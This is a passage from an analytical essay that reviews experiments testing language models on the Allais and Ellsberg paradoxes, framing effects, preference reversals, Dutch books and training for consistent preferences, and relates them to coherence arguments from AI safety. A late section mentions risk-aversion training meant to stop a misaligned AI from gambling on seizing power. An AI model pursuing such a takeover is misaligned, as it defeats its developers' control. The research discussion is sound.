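Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024), in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, gave both paradoxes to a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. For Allais they used a pair of gambles by Kahneman and Tversky with smaller prizes:

| | 33% | 1% | 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $2,500 | $0 | z |
| Gamble B | $2,400 | $2,400 | z |

The shared payoff z is $2,400 in the first choice and $0 in the second. Most people take B in the first and A in the second, which is Allais's pattern. GPT-4 took A both times. It calculated the average payoffs ($2,409 against $2,400, then $825 against $816) and chose the larger. In the common-ratio problem, it took the chance of $4,000 over the $3,000 option in both pairs for the same reason.

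GPT-4 passed because it treated every dollar as equally valuable, and anyone who maximises average winnings satisfies independence. In Allais's own table, the same rule would favour gamble 2, which pays $1.39 million on average, but few people would give up a certain $1 million for that reason.

On Ellsberg's urn, GPT-4 gave the usual human answers, choosing the bet with known chances in both pairs. Part of its reasoning was the false claim that a bet with exactly 60 winning balls had a better chance of winning than one with somewhere between 30 and 90. Nobandegani and colleagues are therefore cautious about calling this ambiguity aversion.

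They then added an "invariance principle" to the prompt, under which you can remove any event two options share before choosing between them. This is close to Savage's sure-thing principle. GPT-4 removed the shared colour from the second pair and chose red in both pairs, so the violation disappeared. But it still showed a preference for known chances, justifying red by saying that the urn certainly holds 30 red balls and might hold no yellow ones.

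These results are now mainly of historical interest. The model's answers varied between runs even at a temperature of 0, which should make a model least random. Nobandegani and colleagues also acknowledge that the problems may have been in GPT-4's training data.

### Testing the four axioms

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, or "thinking", before they answer. In January 2026, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on the four axioms of expected utility theory:

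- Completeness: the model answers each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and should pick the same option both times.
- Transitivity: its choices among three options, taken two at a time, should not form a cycle.
- Continuity: it chooses between a certain $20 and a lottery between $30 and $10, while the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. It should switch only once.
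- Independence: it chooses between two lotteries, then between the same two after mixing each with a third. Its preference should not reverse.

Reasoning models satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered directly. Tak and colleagues conclude that the latter often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

A good score on these tests does not rule out Allais preferences, however. In the example for independence, one option pays $30 with a 67% chance, the other pays $20 with the same chance, and both pay $10 otherwise. The first is at least as good whatever happens, so a follower of Buchak's theory would choose it too. She would also pass the continuity test. With r(p) = p² and utility linear in money, she switches once, between 70% and 75%. In both tests the prompt also told the model to maximise its monetary gain, which leaves little room for an attitude to risk.

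The completeness test mostly measures sensitivity to order. An agent with a preferential gap between two options could pass by always choosing the same one, so the test can't distinguish such a gap from a preference.

Another of their experiments is more informative, because the prompt did not say what to maximise. The model chose between a sure amount and a gamble. With thinking enabled, Qwen3-4B switched sharply to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure amount. An agent that follows averages this closely would not have Allais preferences. But the gambles in this task had a 30% to 70% chance of winning, whereas the choice between gambles 1 and 2 depends on the difference between a 99% chance of winning and certainty.

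This behaviour was also easy to change. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when prompted to act like a frightened person, and when prompted to act angry, it gambled even where the sure amount was larger than the gamble's average payoff. The model may just have been playing the role it was given, but if so, its risk neutrality may also be a role it plays by default.

### A strong preference for the known urn

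Tak and colleagues also offered the models two urns. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing a red ball from either urn won the same prize. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, more consistently than people typically do. Qwen3-8B was erratic, and the version of Olmo 3 without thinking mostly followed the order of the options, which made it seem indifferent to ambiguity.

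These choices do not establish Ellsberg's pattern, because the models were offered bets only on red. A model that assumed red balls were scarce in the unknown urn would make the same choices without violating expected utility theory. An experimenter would have to offer bets on black as well to rule out that explanation.

The equal prizes are also a problem. If a model treats red and black as equally likely in the unknown urn, the two bets have the same expected value, so it loses nothing by always taking the known one. Elga and Gustafsson's money pump doesn't work on agents who care about ambiguity only to break ties. Offering $29 on the known urn against $30 on the unknown one would be more revealing.

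### More human or more rational

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trend that at first seems to conflict with these results. The current draft is from January 2026, but they began the work in 2023 and tested models of that period, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used published questions from psychology, six about preferences and ten about beliefs.

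On the six preference questions, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten questions about beliefs, newer and larger models answered less like people and were more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power make them better at statistics. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers only modestly more rational.

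This trend comes from models that predate the reasoning models that Tak and colleagues tested, so the two results don't contradict each other. Neither group tested a frontier model released in 2026, nor did Nobandegani and colleagues, so we can't infer from their results how the leading models now answer Allais's or Ellsberg's questions.

One problem that Bini and colleagues describe from Kahneman and Tversky does not involve the independence axiom. In one version, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the other, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second.

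### Changing the order and the frame

People who answer this way violate description invariance, the requirement to make the same choice however the same options are described. Buchak's theory and maxmin both satisfy it because they assign values to options, not to their descriptions. A model that violates it therefore isn't following either of the theories that permit the Allais and Ellsberg preferences.

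In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models on three pairs of gambles that they wrote to resemble the classic problems without copying them. They varied the order of the gambles, described the payoffs as either gains or losses, and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a short mathematical justification. They gave each model each version ten times, and also gave the gambles to 360 people.

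Their measure of order consistency compares how often a model picks a gamble under each order. If it picks the gamble 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second, the difference is 0.6 and the consistency is 0.4.

The models fell into two groups. The reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like an agent who maximises average payoff, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. Changing the order or framing had little effect on their choices. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved as conversational models, with correlations below 0.5. Order, framing and being asked for an explanation all strongly affected their choices, and framing affected them more than it affected people. None of the seven models matched the human answers closely, with the highest correlation at 0.42.

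Ge and colleagues think training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the difference. The chat version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B behaves like the conversational group, while the version trained for mathematics behaves like the reasoning group. A model that turns both descriptions into the same calculation will give the same answer to each.

They also replaced the stated odds with a list of past payoffs. For example, they might show a model 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing instead of telling it that a gamble has a 70% chance of paying $100. Every frontier model then moved away from maximising the average payoff, and the conversational ones moved much further than the others. But this changes more than the wording, because 20 results leave some doubt about the true odds.

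### When reasoning models respond to the frame

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, found that framing can affect reasoning models too. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the reasoning model o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking. The models made 2,550 choices, most of them in newly written scenarios, each with three options of equal average payoff.

In one scenario, a coach chooses tactics for the last two minutes of a championship game. The models chose the riskiest tactic 86% of the time when the team was behind and the safest 89% of the time when the score was level. Both reasoning models shifted about as much as the others. The effect reversed in a scenario about changing careers, where the models chose safer options more often when the text emphasised losses. There was hardly any effect in a scenario about a merger. When Payne removed the stories and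 gave GPT-4o and o3 only the numbers, the framing effect disappeared.

However, the two versions of the championship scenario describe different situations. In one the score is level, and in the other the team is 15 points down. A coach that far behind has good reason to take risks, because a safe half-point won't win the game. So a model can choose differently in the two versions without violating description invariance.

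The equal averages may also explain why Payne's results differ from those of Ge and colleagues. In Ge and colleagues' gambles, an agent who maximises average payoff prefers one option, but in Payne's scenarios she is indifferent, so her choice can change with the frame without being inconsistent. Reasoning models may ignore the frame when a calculation favours one option and follow it when the options tie.

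### Saving 200 or losing 400

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested six models in November 2026, all answering without a reasoning step. Each scenario puts 600 people, $600,000, 600 machines or 600 hectares at risk. The safe option keeps a third of what is at risk for certain, and the risky option keeps either everything or nothing. They framed the same facts as gains or losses. In the disease scenario, for example, they described the safe option as 200 people being saved for certain in one version and 400 people dying for certain in the other.

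The models made 11,519 choices in all. The next table covers the versions in which each topic appears once in each frame. Before choosing, a model could sometimes read a few cards with more information about the options:

| Model | Safe choices, gain frame, no cards | Safe choices, loss frame, no cards | Gap with no cards | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
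| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |

(The gaps are in percentage points, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.)

All six models gambled much more often when the text described losses. In two of the four topics, the options have equal averages, so a model could again be indifferent and choose based on the wording. In the other two, the text gives the chance of success only as a range from 10% to 50%. Indifference seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the experiment can't rule it out.

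With cards, most of the gaps shrank. Most of the cards listed drawbacks of the risky option. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time in the gain frame, so a further push towards it could change their choices mainly in the loss frame, which narrows the gap. The smaller gaps therefore don't show that more information made the models less sensitive to wording.

Framing can also affect the advice models give. Chandramouli and Gernand describe a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who stated the same probability as a gain or as a loss in high-stakes requests for advice. Across seven models, the framing changed the type of recommendation in about a third of matched prompt sets. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were direct reversals.

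### One vote in two wordings

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found an even larger shift in a voting problem. They gave 82 models from 11 families two prompts, testing each model 20 times on each prompt and asking for a one-letter answer. In both prompts, everybody alive must choose A or B. In the first, those who choose A survive, and those who choose B die if fewer than half of all people choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B.

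Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice. The models chose it in 4.3% of trials with the first prompt and 68.8% with the second. The rate rose from 0% to 100% for the Mistral models, from 9% to 71% for the GPT models, and only from 25% to 35% for the DeepSeek models.

The prompts have the same payoffs only if the reader fills in what each leaves out. The first states that choosing A is safe but omits that everyone survives if B wins. The second states that everyone survives if B wins but leaves the reader to infer that A is always safe. Some models may therefore have answered a slightly different question for each prompt.

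Even a reader who fills in the missing details correctly could have a reason to change her vote when the wording changes. Whether B is safe depends on how other people vote, and they are presumably reading the same prompt. If the second wording makes B seem the natural choice, more people will choose it, and B becomes less dangerous. The 64.5-point difference shows that wording strongly affects these models' choices, but it is weaker evidence of inconsistent preferences than the differences in the previous table.

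### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A researcher can also vary the task by asking a model either to choose between two gambles or to give the lowest price at which it would sell each. One gamble might offer an 80% chance of $10, and the other a 25% chance of $32. An expected utility maximiser would choose the gamble they priced higher, and so would someone who follows Buchak's theory.

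A preregistered experiment in 2026 compared the choices and prices given by Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of this kind and 8 in which one gamble was plainly better. With three formats, two levels of reasoning and ten repetitions of each question, this came to 25,920 calls, with no memory carried between them.

Let c be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and v the probability that the safer gamble gets the higher price when we draw one price for each gamble at random. (A tie counts as half.) The rate of disagreement is then

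c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time. If we pair its choices and prices at random, they conflict in 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59% of pairs. Some of that could be chance, since two random answers often disagree. But at least 80% − 35% = 45% of pairs must conflict, however we match the answers.

In the main format, the four models averaged:

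| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Least possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

More reasoning reduced total disagreement by almost 18 percentage points, but the minimum possible disagreement fell by only 7. Much of the improvement therefore came from answers becoming less random, and most of the systematic conflict remained. The models rarely gave conflicting answers when one gamble was plainly better, so they could compare gambles that involved no trade-off.

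Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s. One explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. Another is that the models learned the pattern from published examples. The experiment's results fit both explanations. The write-up is unfinished, but the models are much newer than those in the tests of Allais and Ellsberg, and the result shows that even extended reasoning doesn't guarantee a single ranking of gambles.

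Tak and colleagues found another inconsistency in prices. They asked Qwen3-4B, with thinking enabled, for the lowest price at which it would sell everyday items such as mugs and the highest price it would pay for them. On average, it would sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89. People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay for it, which protects them from buying an item and then selling it for less.

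### Reading preferences from probabilities

These experiments infer preferences from the answers a model gives. In July 2026, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, proposed a more direct method. Before a model produces each word or part of a word, known as a token, it computes a score for every token it could produce. If u(A) is the score for the token "A" and t is the temperature, the probability of answering "A" is

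P(A) = exp(u(A)/t) / the sum of exp(u(i)/t) over all tokens i.

If the model has to answer "A" or "B", the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores:

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = (u(A) − u(B))/t.

Buchanan and Foster treat this difference as the strength of the model's preference. Economists use the same formula for human choices but must estimate the scores from behaviour. Anyone can read the scores directly from an open model. For closed models, Buchanan and Foster estimate them from repeated answers.

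In one experiment, twelve models chose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and another with 12% and 20%. The models almost always ranked investments transitively and preferred a higher return for the same risk. But the strength of their preferences changed when an investment moved to another place in the list, and could also change when the list included a third investment that was worse than one of the others in every respect. The second effect violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns extra options on a menu. This condition is different from the independence axiom, which concerns the parts of a lottery.

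Such shifts change which option a model is more likely to choose only when the two options start out almost equally likely. Suppose that the temperature is 1 and that changing the menu lowers A's advantage by 0.4. If the advantage was 3, the probability of choosing A falls only from 95% to 93%. If it was 0.2, the probability falls from 55% to 45%, and B becomes the more likely choice.

All twelve models were risk-averse, unlike Qwen3-4B in Tak and colleagues' experiments. The difference may come from the method, since a model that must answer with a single token can't first write out a calculation. If so, the same model's attitude to risk may depend on whether it reasons before answering.

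Helzner's *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, also published in July 2026, uses a similar formula to measure how closely an agent follows expected utility theory. In his model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(α × its expected utility). An agent with α = 0 chooses at random, and as α grows, the agent gets closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. The method doesn't need an answer key, which is useful when experts disagree about the right choice.

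As an illustration, Helzner estimated α for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each on insurance claims and on bets with Ellsberg-style urns, at different temperatures. He detected an effect of temperature in two of the four combinations of model and task. At realistic sample sizes, he could infer little from the choices about the models' beliefs and utilities separately, and he does not use the estimates to rank the models by rationality.

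He also does not offer the urn results as a test for ambiguity aversion, because his model assumes that the agent has a single probability function. A maxmin agent with Ellsberg's preferences could therefore choose the same way every time and still get a low α.

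## Applying the requirements to agents whose preferences change with wording

The argument from the coin-first tree combines a choice on heads with a choice on tails, so it can count against an agent's preferences only if the agent has the same preferences at both nodes. This assumption is usually fair for a person but poor for a language model, whose choice between two options can depend on how they are worded.

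The argument also requires an agent that knows which choices are coming and still exists at the end to bear the loss. A model that answers each question in a separate session, with no record of the others, meets neither condition.

### Two wordings in one tree

Suppose a model maximises expected utility under each of two wordings, but with different utilities. Under a cautious wording, $5M has a utility of 1.05, and under a bold wording, it has a utility of 1.5. Nothing and $1M are worth 0 and 1 under both. Allais's gambles then have these values:

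| | Cautious wording | Bold wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.995 | 1.04 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.105 | 0.15 |

The model takes gambles 1 and 3 under the cautious wording and gambles 2 and 4 under the bold one. Each pattern satisfies independence.

If the model faces the coin-first tree with the cautious wording on heads and the bold wording on tails, it pays $1 on heads to have gamble 1 instead of gamble 2, and $1 on tails to have gamble 4 instead of gamble 3. It ends up with the same odds as if it had gone down at both nodes for free, but with $1 less. Under either wording, the model would rank this plan below going down at both nodes before the toss.

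If the wordings are swapped, the model takes gamble 2 on heads and gamble 3 on tails and pays nothing, so whoever writes the questions decides whether it loses the dollar.

The model violates description invariance, which is a separate requirement from independence, but an observer who recorded only the gambles and the choices would conclude that it had Allais preferences. The model satisfies independence, whereas a follower of Buchak's theory can violate independence while satisfying description invariance. A change of wording can cost an agent money even when no lottery is involved. If it prefers a mug to a pen under one wording and the pen to the mug under another, it may pay a dollar to swap and another dollar to swap back.

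Description invariance must also hold before we can apply independence to the gambles themselves. Independence links a preference between gambles 1 and 2 to a preference between gambles 3 and 4. If the model's choice within each pair depends on the wording, it has no preference between the gambles themselves, and we can apply the axiom only to one wording at a time.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) treats this kind of reversal as a different failure from preferences that drift over time or an inability to reason about hypothetical cases. It argues that when bidders' preferences depend on their prompts, a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction loses its usual guarantee that bidders do best by reporting their true values, though other auction designs may still work.

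Description invariance needs a limit, because wording can carry information, as it may have done in Wang and Zhang's voting problem. It can also take a long calculation to discover that two descriptions are equivalent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, counts the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the classical picture of agents as utility maximisers. It seems fair to require the same choice only when the agent can readily tell that the options are the same.

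### Whose preferences they are

We could attribute the preferences to the trained model, to the model under one fixed prompt, to an average over many prompts, or to the whole deployed system. A violation of the requirements means something different in each case.

The trained model is a set of numerical weights, which stay the same whatever the prompt. A tester who sampled prompts as widely as possible would probably find many violations. Qwen3-4B, for example, almost stopped gambling when told to act frightened. But a novelist doesn't have inconsistent preferences just because she writes a timid character and a reckless one, and a model trained on text by millions of people can also write in many voices. A violation at this level means, unsurprisingly, that the weights don't determine one set of preferences.

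In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note that cognitive science distinguishes competence (an underlying ability) from performance (observed behaviour). They describe an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when there were 30 letters but 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in written text. A model that fails a test of independence under one phrasing might similarly pass it under another.

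We can test the model under one prompt by keeping the standing instructions and question format fixed and changing only the prizes and odds. A violation of independence is then much like a person's, but the result holds only for that prompt. Buchanan and Foster's investment questions come close to this design. Within one template, when both options were the same investment, all but one of the open models tended to favour the one listed first. So even with a fixed prompt, a tester has to vary the order of the options.

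Buchanan and Foster remove the effect of order by asking each question in both orders and averaging the strength of preference. One could average across wordings in the same way. Averaging the two utilities in the example gives $5M a utility of 1.275, so an agent with the averaged utilities takes gambles 2 and 4 and satisfies independence. But the model in the tree still loses the dollar, because its choice at each node depends on the wording used there and not on the average.

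Counting choices across wordings instead can create an inconsistency that no single wording has. Suppose a model ranks the options, from best to worst, A, B, C under one wording, B, C, A under a second, and C, A, B under a third. It prefers A to B under two of the three wordings, B to C under two, and C to A under two, so the majority preference is a cycle. An average can summarise a model's tendencies, but an inconsistency in it matters for action only if someone builds a system that acts on the average.

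The deployed system combines the model with its instructions, its memory of earlier exchanges and any rules about what it may do. It is the most natural subject for a sequential argument because it can persist through a whole decision tree, keep to a plan and control an account. To test it, we can run the whole tree, change the wording between nodes and check the account balance. A violation then means the system's owner can lose money.

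The system can also be more consistent than the model inside it. A rule that converts every offer into a standard table of payoffs and odds would prevent the loss in the example, if the conversion were reliable. A record of the original plan could let the system choose resolutely. But memory can also create inconsistencies, because the earlier conversation becomes part of the prompt for the next choice.

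### Separating noise, framing and a stable Allais pattern

An apparent Allais pattern in a model's answers can come from random variation, from the wording or from a stable preference. To tell them apart, we need to ask about both of Allais's pairs under every wording, many times, in separate sessions and with the options in both orders. Here are three imaginary models, with the share of answers that go to the safer gamble (gamble 1 or 3):

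| | Wording A, gambles 1 and 2 | Wording A, gambles 3 and 4 | Wording B, gambles 1 and 2 | Wording B, gambles 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Framing effect | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Stable Allais pattern | 95% | 10% | 95% | 10% |

If we ask the random model about each pair once, it picks gambles 1 and 4 with probability 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. If we repeat the questions, we find that it picks gambles 2 and 3 just as often. The framing model gives steady answers, so repetition alone doesn't show that they depend on the wording. If we used wording A for the first pair and wording B for the second, we would see 95% and then 10%, the same as with the stable Allais pattern. We can tell the framing model from the stable pattern only by comparing both pairs under the same wording.

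Echenique and Tserenjigmid's stricter test, which looks for a change in the majority choice between the two pairs, can be used in this design by applying it to each wording separately. A model with a stable Allais pattern should show this change under every wording or nearly every one. If it shows the change under only one, we can attribute Allais preferences to the model only under that prompt.

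Wang and Zhang used 20 repetitions, which is enough to tell a shift from 0% to 100% apart from noise. But a share near one half has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 20 answers, compared with 5 points with 100. Their experiment also had no second pair of gambles, so it could not detect an Allais pattern.

A good test would also vary the prizes and deduct a small sum from the preferred gambles, to rule out tie-breaking. It could then give the model the coin-first tree with the wording held fixed. If the model still paid the dollar whether the coin landed heads or tails, Gustafsson's argument would apply to it, at least under that wording. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on language models.

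### Betting against fifteen models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to forecast stock returns. They then calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting at the probabilities the models stated.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the next day's return would fall in a range just below zero, 0.3833 that it would fall in a range just above, and 0.8167 that it would fall in one or the other. The two parts add up to only 0.7833. So the trader stakes a third of a unit on each part and a third against the whole. Whatever the return, the payouts cancel, and the trader keeps

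(0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3 ≈ 0.011 per unit staked.

Andrews and Sarkar compute the largest such profit over all combinations of bets. It is zero exactly when some probability function fits all the forecasts. It also equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts consistent, where the size of a change is the furthest that any one forecast moves.

For each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date, they asked 14 questions about the next day's return, each in its own session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.0021 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. So to make Mistral's forecasts consistent, at least one of the 14 probabilities would have to change by about 20 percentage points on average. The models differed much less in accuracy. Their average squared errors were all between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more consistent models also tended to be more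 accurate.

Further tests, on GPT-OSS-120B only, help to explain the profit:

- Rounding could account for at most 0.00005.
- Random variation is not the main cause. The model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, and averaging the answers reduced the profit only modestly.
- Logical connections between questions matter. With the number of questions held fixed, the profit was higher when the events were more closely linked, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.
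- Asking all 14 questions together brought the profit down to about what rounding would produce.
- Adding an irrelevant note could raise the profit about tenfold. The notes mentioned, for example, that the user had drunk coffee or had a phone battery at 70%.

One of the most damaging notes gave the user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. This can't have been informative, since the same note accompanied questions about both an event and its opposite.

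The contradictions arose between sessions and nearly vanished when one session contained all 14 questions, which bears on whether the model as a whole or a single session is inconsistent. A user who asks one question at a time still gets inconsistent forecasts, but a deployed system could avoid most of the problem by asking the model about related events together.

The profit from these Dutch books is best read as a measure of how far the forecasts are from any single probability function. It does not test independence, because forecasts are beliefs, and Buchak's theory allows an agent with consistent beliefs to have Allais preferences. Nobody actually traded with the models. The profit is calculated on the assumption that a model would both buy and sell bets at its stated probabilities, which some agents, such as Buchak's Jacob, would refuse to do.

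### Training for coherence

A model can learn to be inconsistent from its training data. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy 2026) illustrates this with two authors who disagree about a claim and write in different styles. Suppose 80% of the text in one style comes from the author who asserts the claim, and 80% of the text in the other style comes from the author who denies it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 when a question is in the first style and 0.2 when it is in the second. Someone could use the second style to buy a bet from the model for 20 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, then use the first style to sell it back for 80 cents.

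The model is right to treat style as evidence about who is writing, but a user's choice of style is not evidence about whether the claim is true. Dragonevskiy therefore requires the model to give the claim the same probability in all wordings that the deployer has declared equivalent, which amounts to description invariance for beliefs. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because ordinary training never compares a model's answers to the same claim in two different wordings.

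His experiments used small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their probabilities were close to consistent within one question format. But a trader who bet across a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format could guarantee an average profit of 0.15 per unit staked against the smallest model and 0.064 against the largest. He then trained the smallest model with a penalty equal to the profit a trader could make from it. On statements paired with their negations, the typical profit fell from 0.237 to 0.003.

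But in half of these runs, the model became more consistent and less accurate. Dragonevskiy found that a model could do this by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so that a statement and its negation always added up to 1, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but didn't match the facts. A trader who relies only on logic can't profit from either model. Independence has a similar loophole, since an agent that is indifferent between all gambles satisfies every version of it.

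Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements whose truth was known mostly solved the problem. The profit between formats averaged 0.041 over ten runs, compared with 0.116 for models trained only to answer correctly, and factual accuracy was about the same. The accuracy penalty alone did not reduce the profit between formats, so the reduction came from the trader.

A related problem affected the measurements of the 7-billion-parameter model before any of this training. The model was almost certain of nearly every answer, and part of its apparent consistency came only from that confidence. Interpreting a low profit therefore also requires checking whether the probabilities track the truth. The work has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, and he kept the dated experimental plans himself instead of registering them.

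### Whether capable agents come to maximise expected utility

Some AI safety researchers expect training or competition to remove such inconsistencies, and so to turn capable AI agents into expected utility maximisers. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises the reasoning. If we can't understand an agent's preferences as maximising expected utility, someone can manipulate it into giving up things it values for no gain. A capable agent would presumably not let that happen.

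In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) sets out an argument from two premises, that violating any of the four axioms makes an agent exploitable and that advanced AI will not be exploitable, because developers will work hard to make it competent. The conclusion is that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility, whatever its internal calculations. Bales adds that this conclusion is useful only if it helps us predict what the AI will do.

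Bales rejects the first premise because nobody has found a money pump against violations of continuity. The closest thing to one is an argument about an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some bad outcome, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller risk. The agent gets something for its penny each time, so it has no guaranteed loss, though its behaviour may look foolish. Thornley's objection to the premise concerns completeness instead. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that no theorem shows that agents who fail to maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to predict behaviour.

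This argument has a separate gap concerning Independence. Gustafsson may be right that resolute choice is irrational, but the prediction about AI rests only on the premise that capable systems avoid losses. A resolute system avoids the fee in the lock-in tree whether or not resolute choice is rational, so pressure to avoid losses wouldn't necessarily remove the system's Allais preferences.

The prediction also depends on losses that actually occur. Preferential Invulnerability lets Gustafsson criticise preferences because they could lead to a loss, even if they never do, but neither training nor a market can penalise a loss that never happens, and an agent might never face the coin-first tree. Sensitivity to wording is easier to exploit, because anyone who talks to a model can reword an offer, and a rewording that works on one copy may work on all of them. So competition might push agents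 towards description invariance sooner than towards independence.

*Math for AI safety* points to reinforcement learning as a more direct reason to expect utility maximisers. In this method, developers give an agent an explicit objective by scoring its actions with a numerical reward and adjusting it to score higher. If the reward is the prize that a gamble pays, the agent with the highest average score maximises the average prize and so satisfies independence. But if people score the choices themselves, the agent will learn to make the choices they approve of. Many people approve of gambles 1 and 4, so reinforcement learning can also produce an agent that violates independence.

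### Choosing on someone else's behalf

A person who delegates decisions to an AI agent (its principal) might want the agent to satisfy independence even if she doesn't. An agent that satisfies it can ignore whatever its options have in common, which makes it easier for several copies to work on separate parts of a problem. She can also inspect a single utility function. She may be unwilling to pay for early commitments or miss free information just because the agent has an attitude to risk that she never chose for it.

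Independence doesn't stop an agent from being cautious. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four open models towards the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is an amount in dollars. An agent with this function values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. It would take Allais's gambles 1 and 3, because it has almost nothing to gain from money beyond the first thousand dollars. The researchers' aim is safety. They hope that an AI with goals its developers didn't intend would accept a modest payment for cooperating, and not gamble on seizing much more.

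They wrote a description of a cautious character and trained each model to behave as if that description were always in its prompt. Then they changed the form of the questions, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task or replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely". On average, the best versions of the two Qwen models still made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of these cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on standard question-and-answer examples. With the two Gemma models, the standard methods did as well or better. So training can make an attitude to risk less dependent on wording, but not reliably. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

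The first reason to follow the principal's own attitude to risk is that the money is hers. If, after thinking it over, she prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3, an expected utility maximiser will make at least one choice that she would reject. Buchanan and Foster make a similar point about caution in general: a model's default attitude to risk may differ from its user's, so delegating a choice to the model can replace the user's preferences with the model's.

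They trained a small Llama model towards two levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045 on their scale, and then used new questions to estimate its risk aversion at 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors each estimate is more than three standard errors from its target. The training also nearly removed the model's tendency to favour one of two identical options. Both targets were forms of expected utility, but the method adjusts the model to match whatever values the trainer supplies, so the trainer could presumably supply risk-weighted values instead.

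A principal with Allais preferences might do better with such an agent than on her own. She could instruct it to keep to her original plan in the lock-in tree, which would save her the fee, and software can follow that instruction without being tempted by the lottery at node 2. She would still have to decide whether she wanted it to turn the lottery down. The agent could help by showing her both plans before the draw and describing them in more than one way, to check that her answer didn't depend on the wording.

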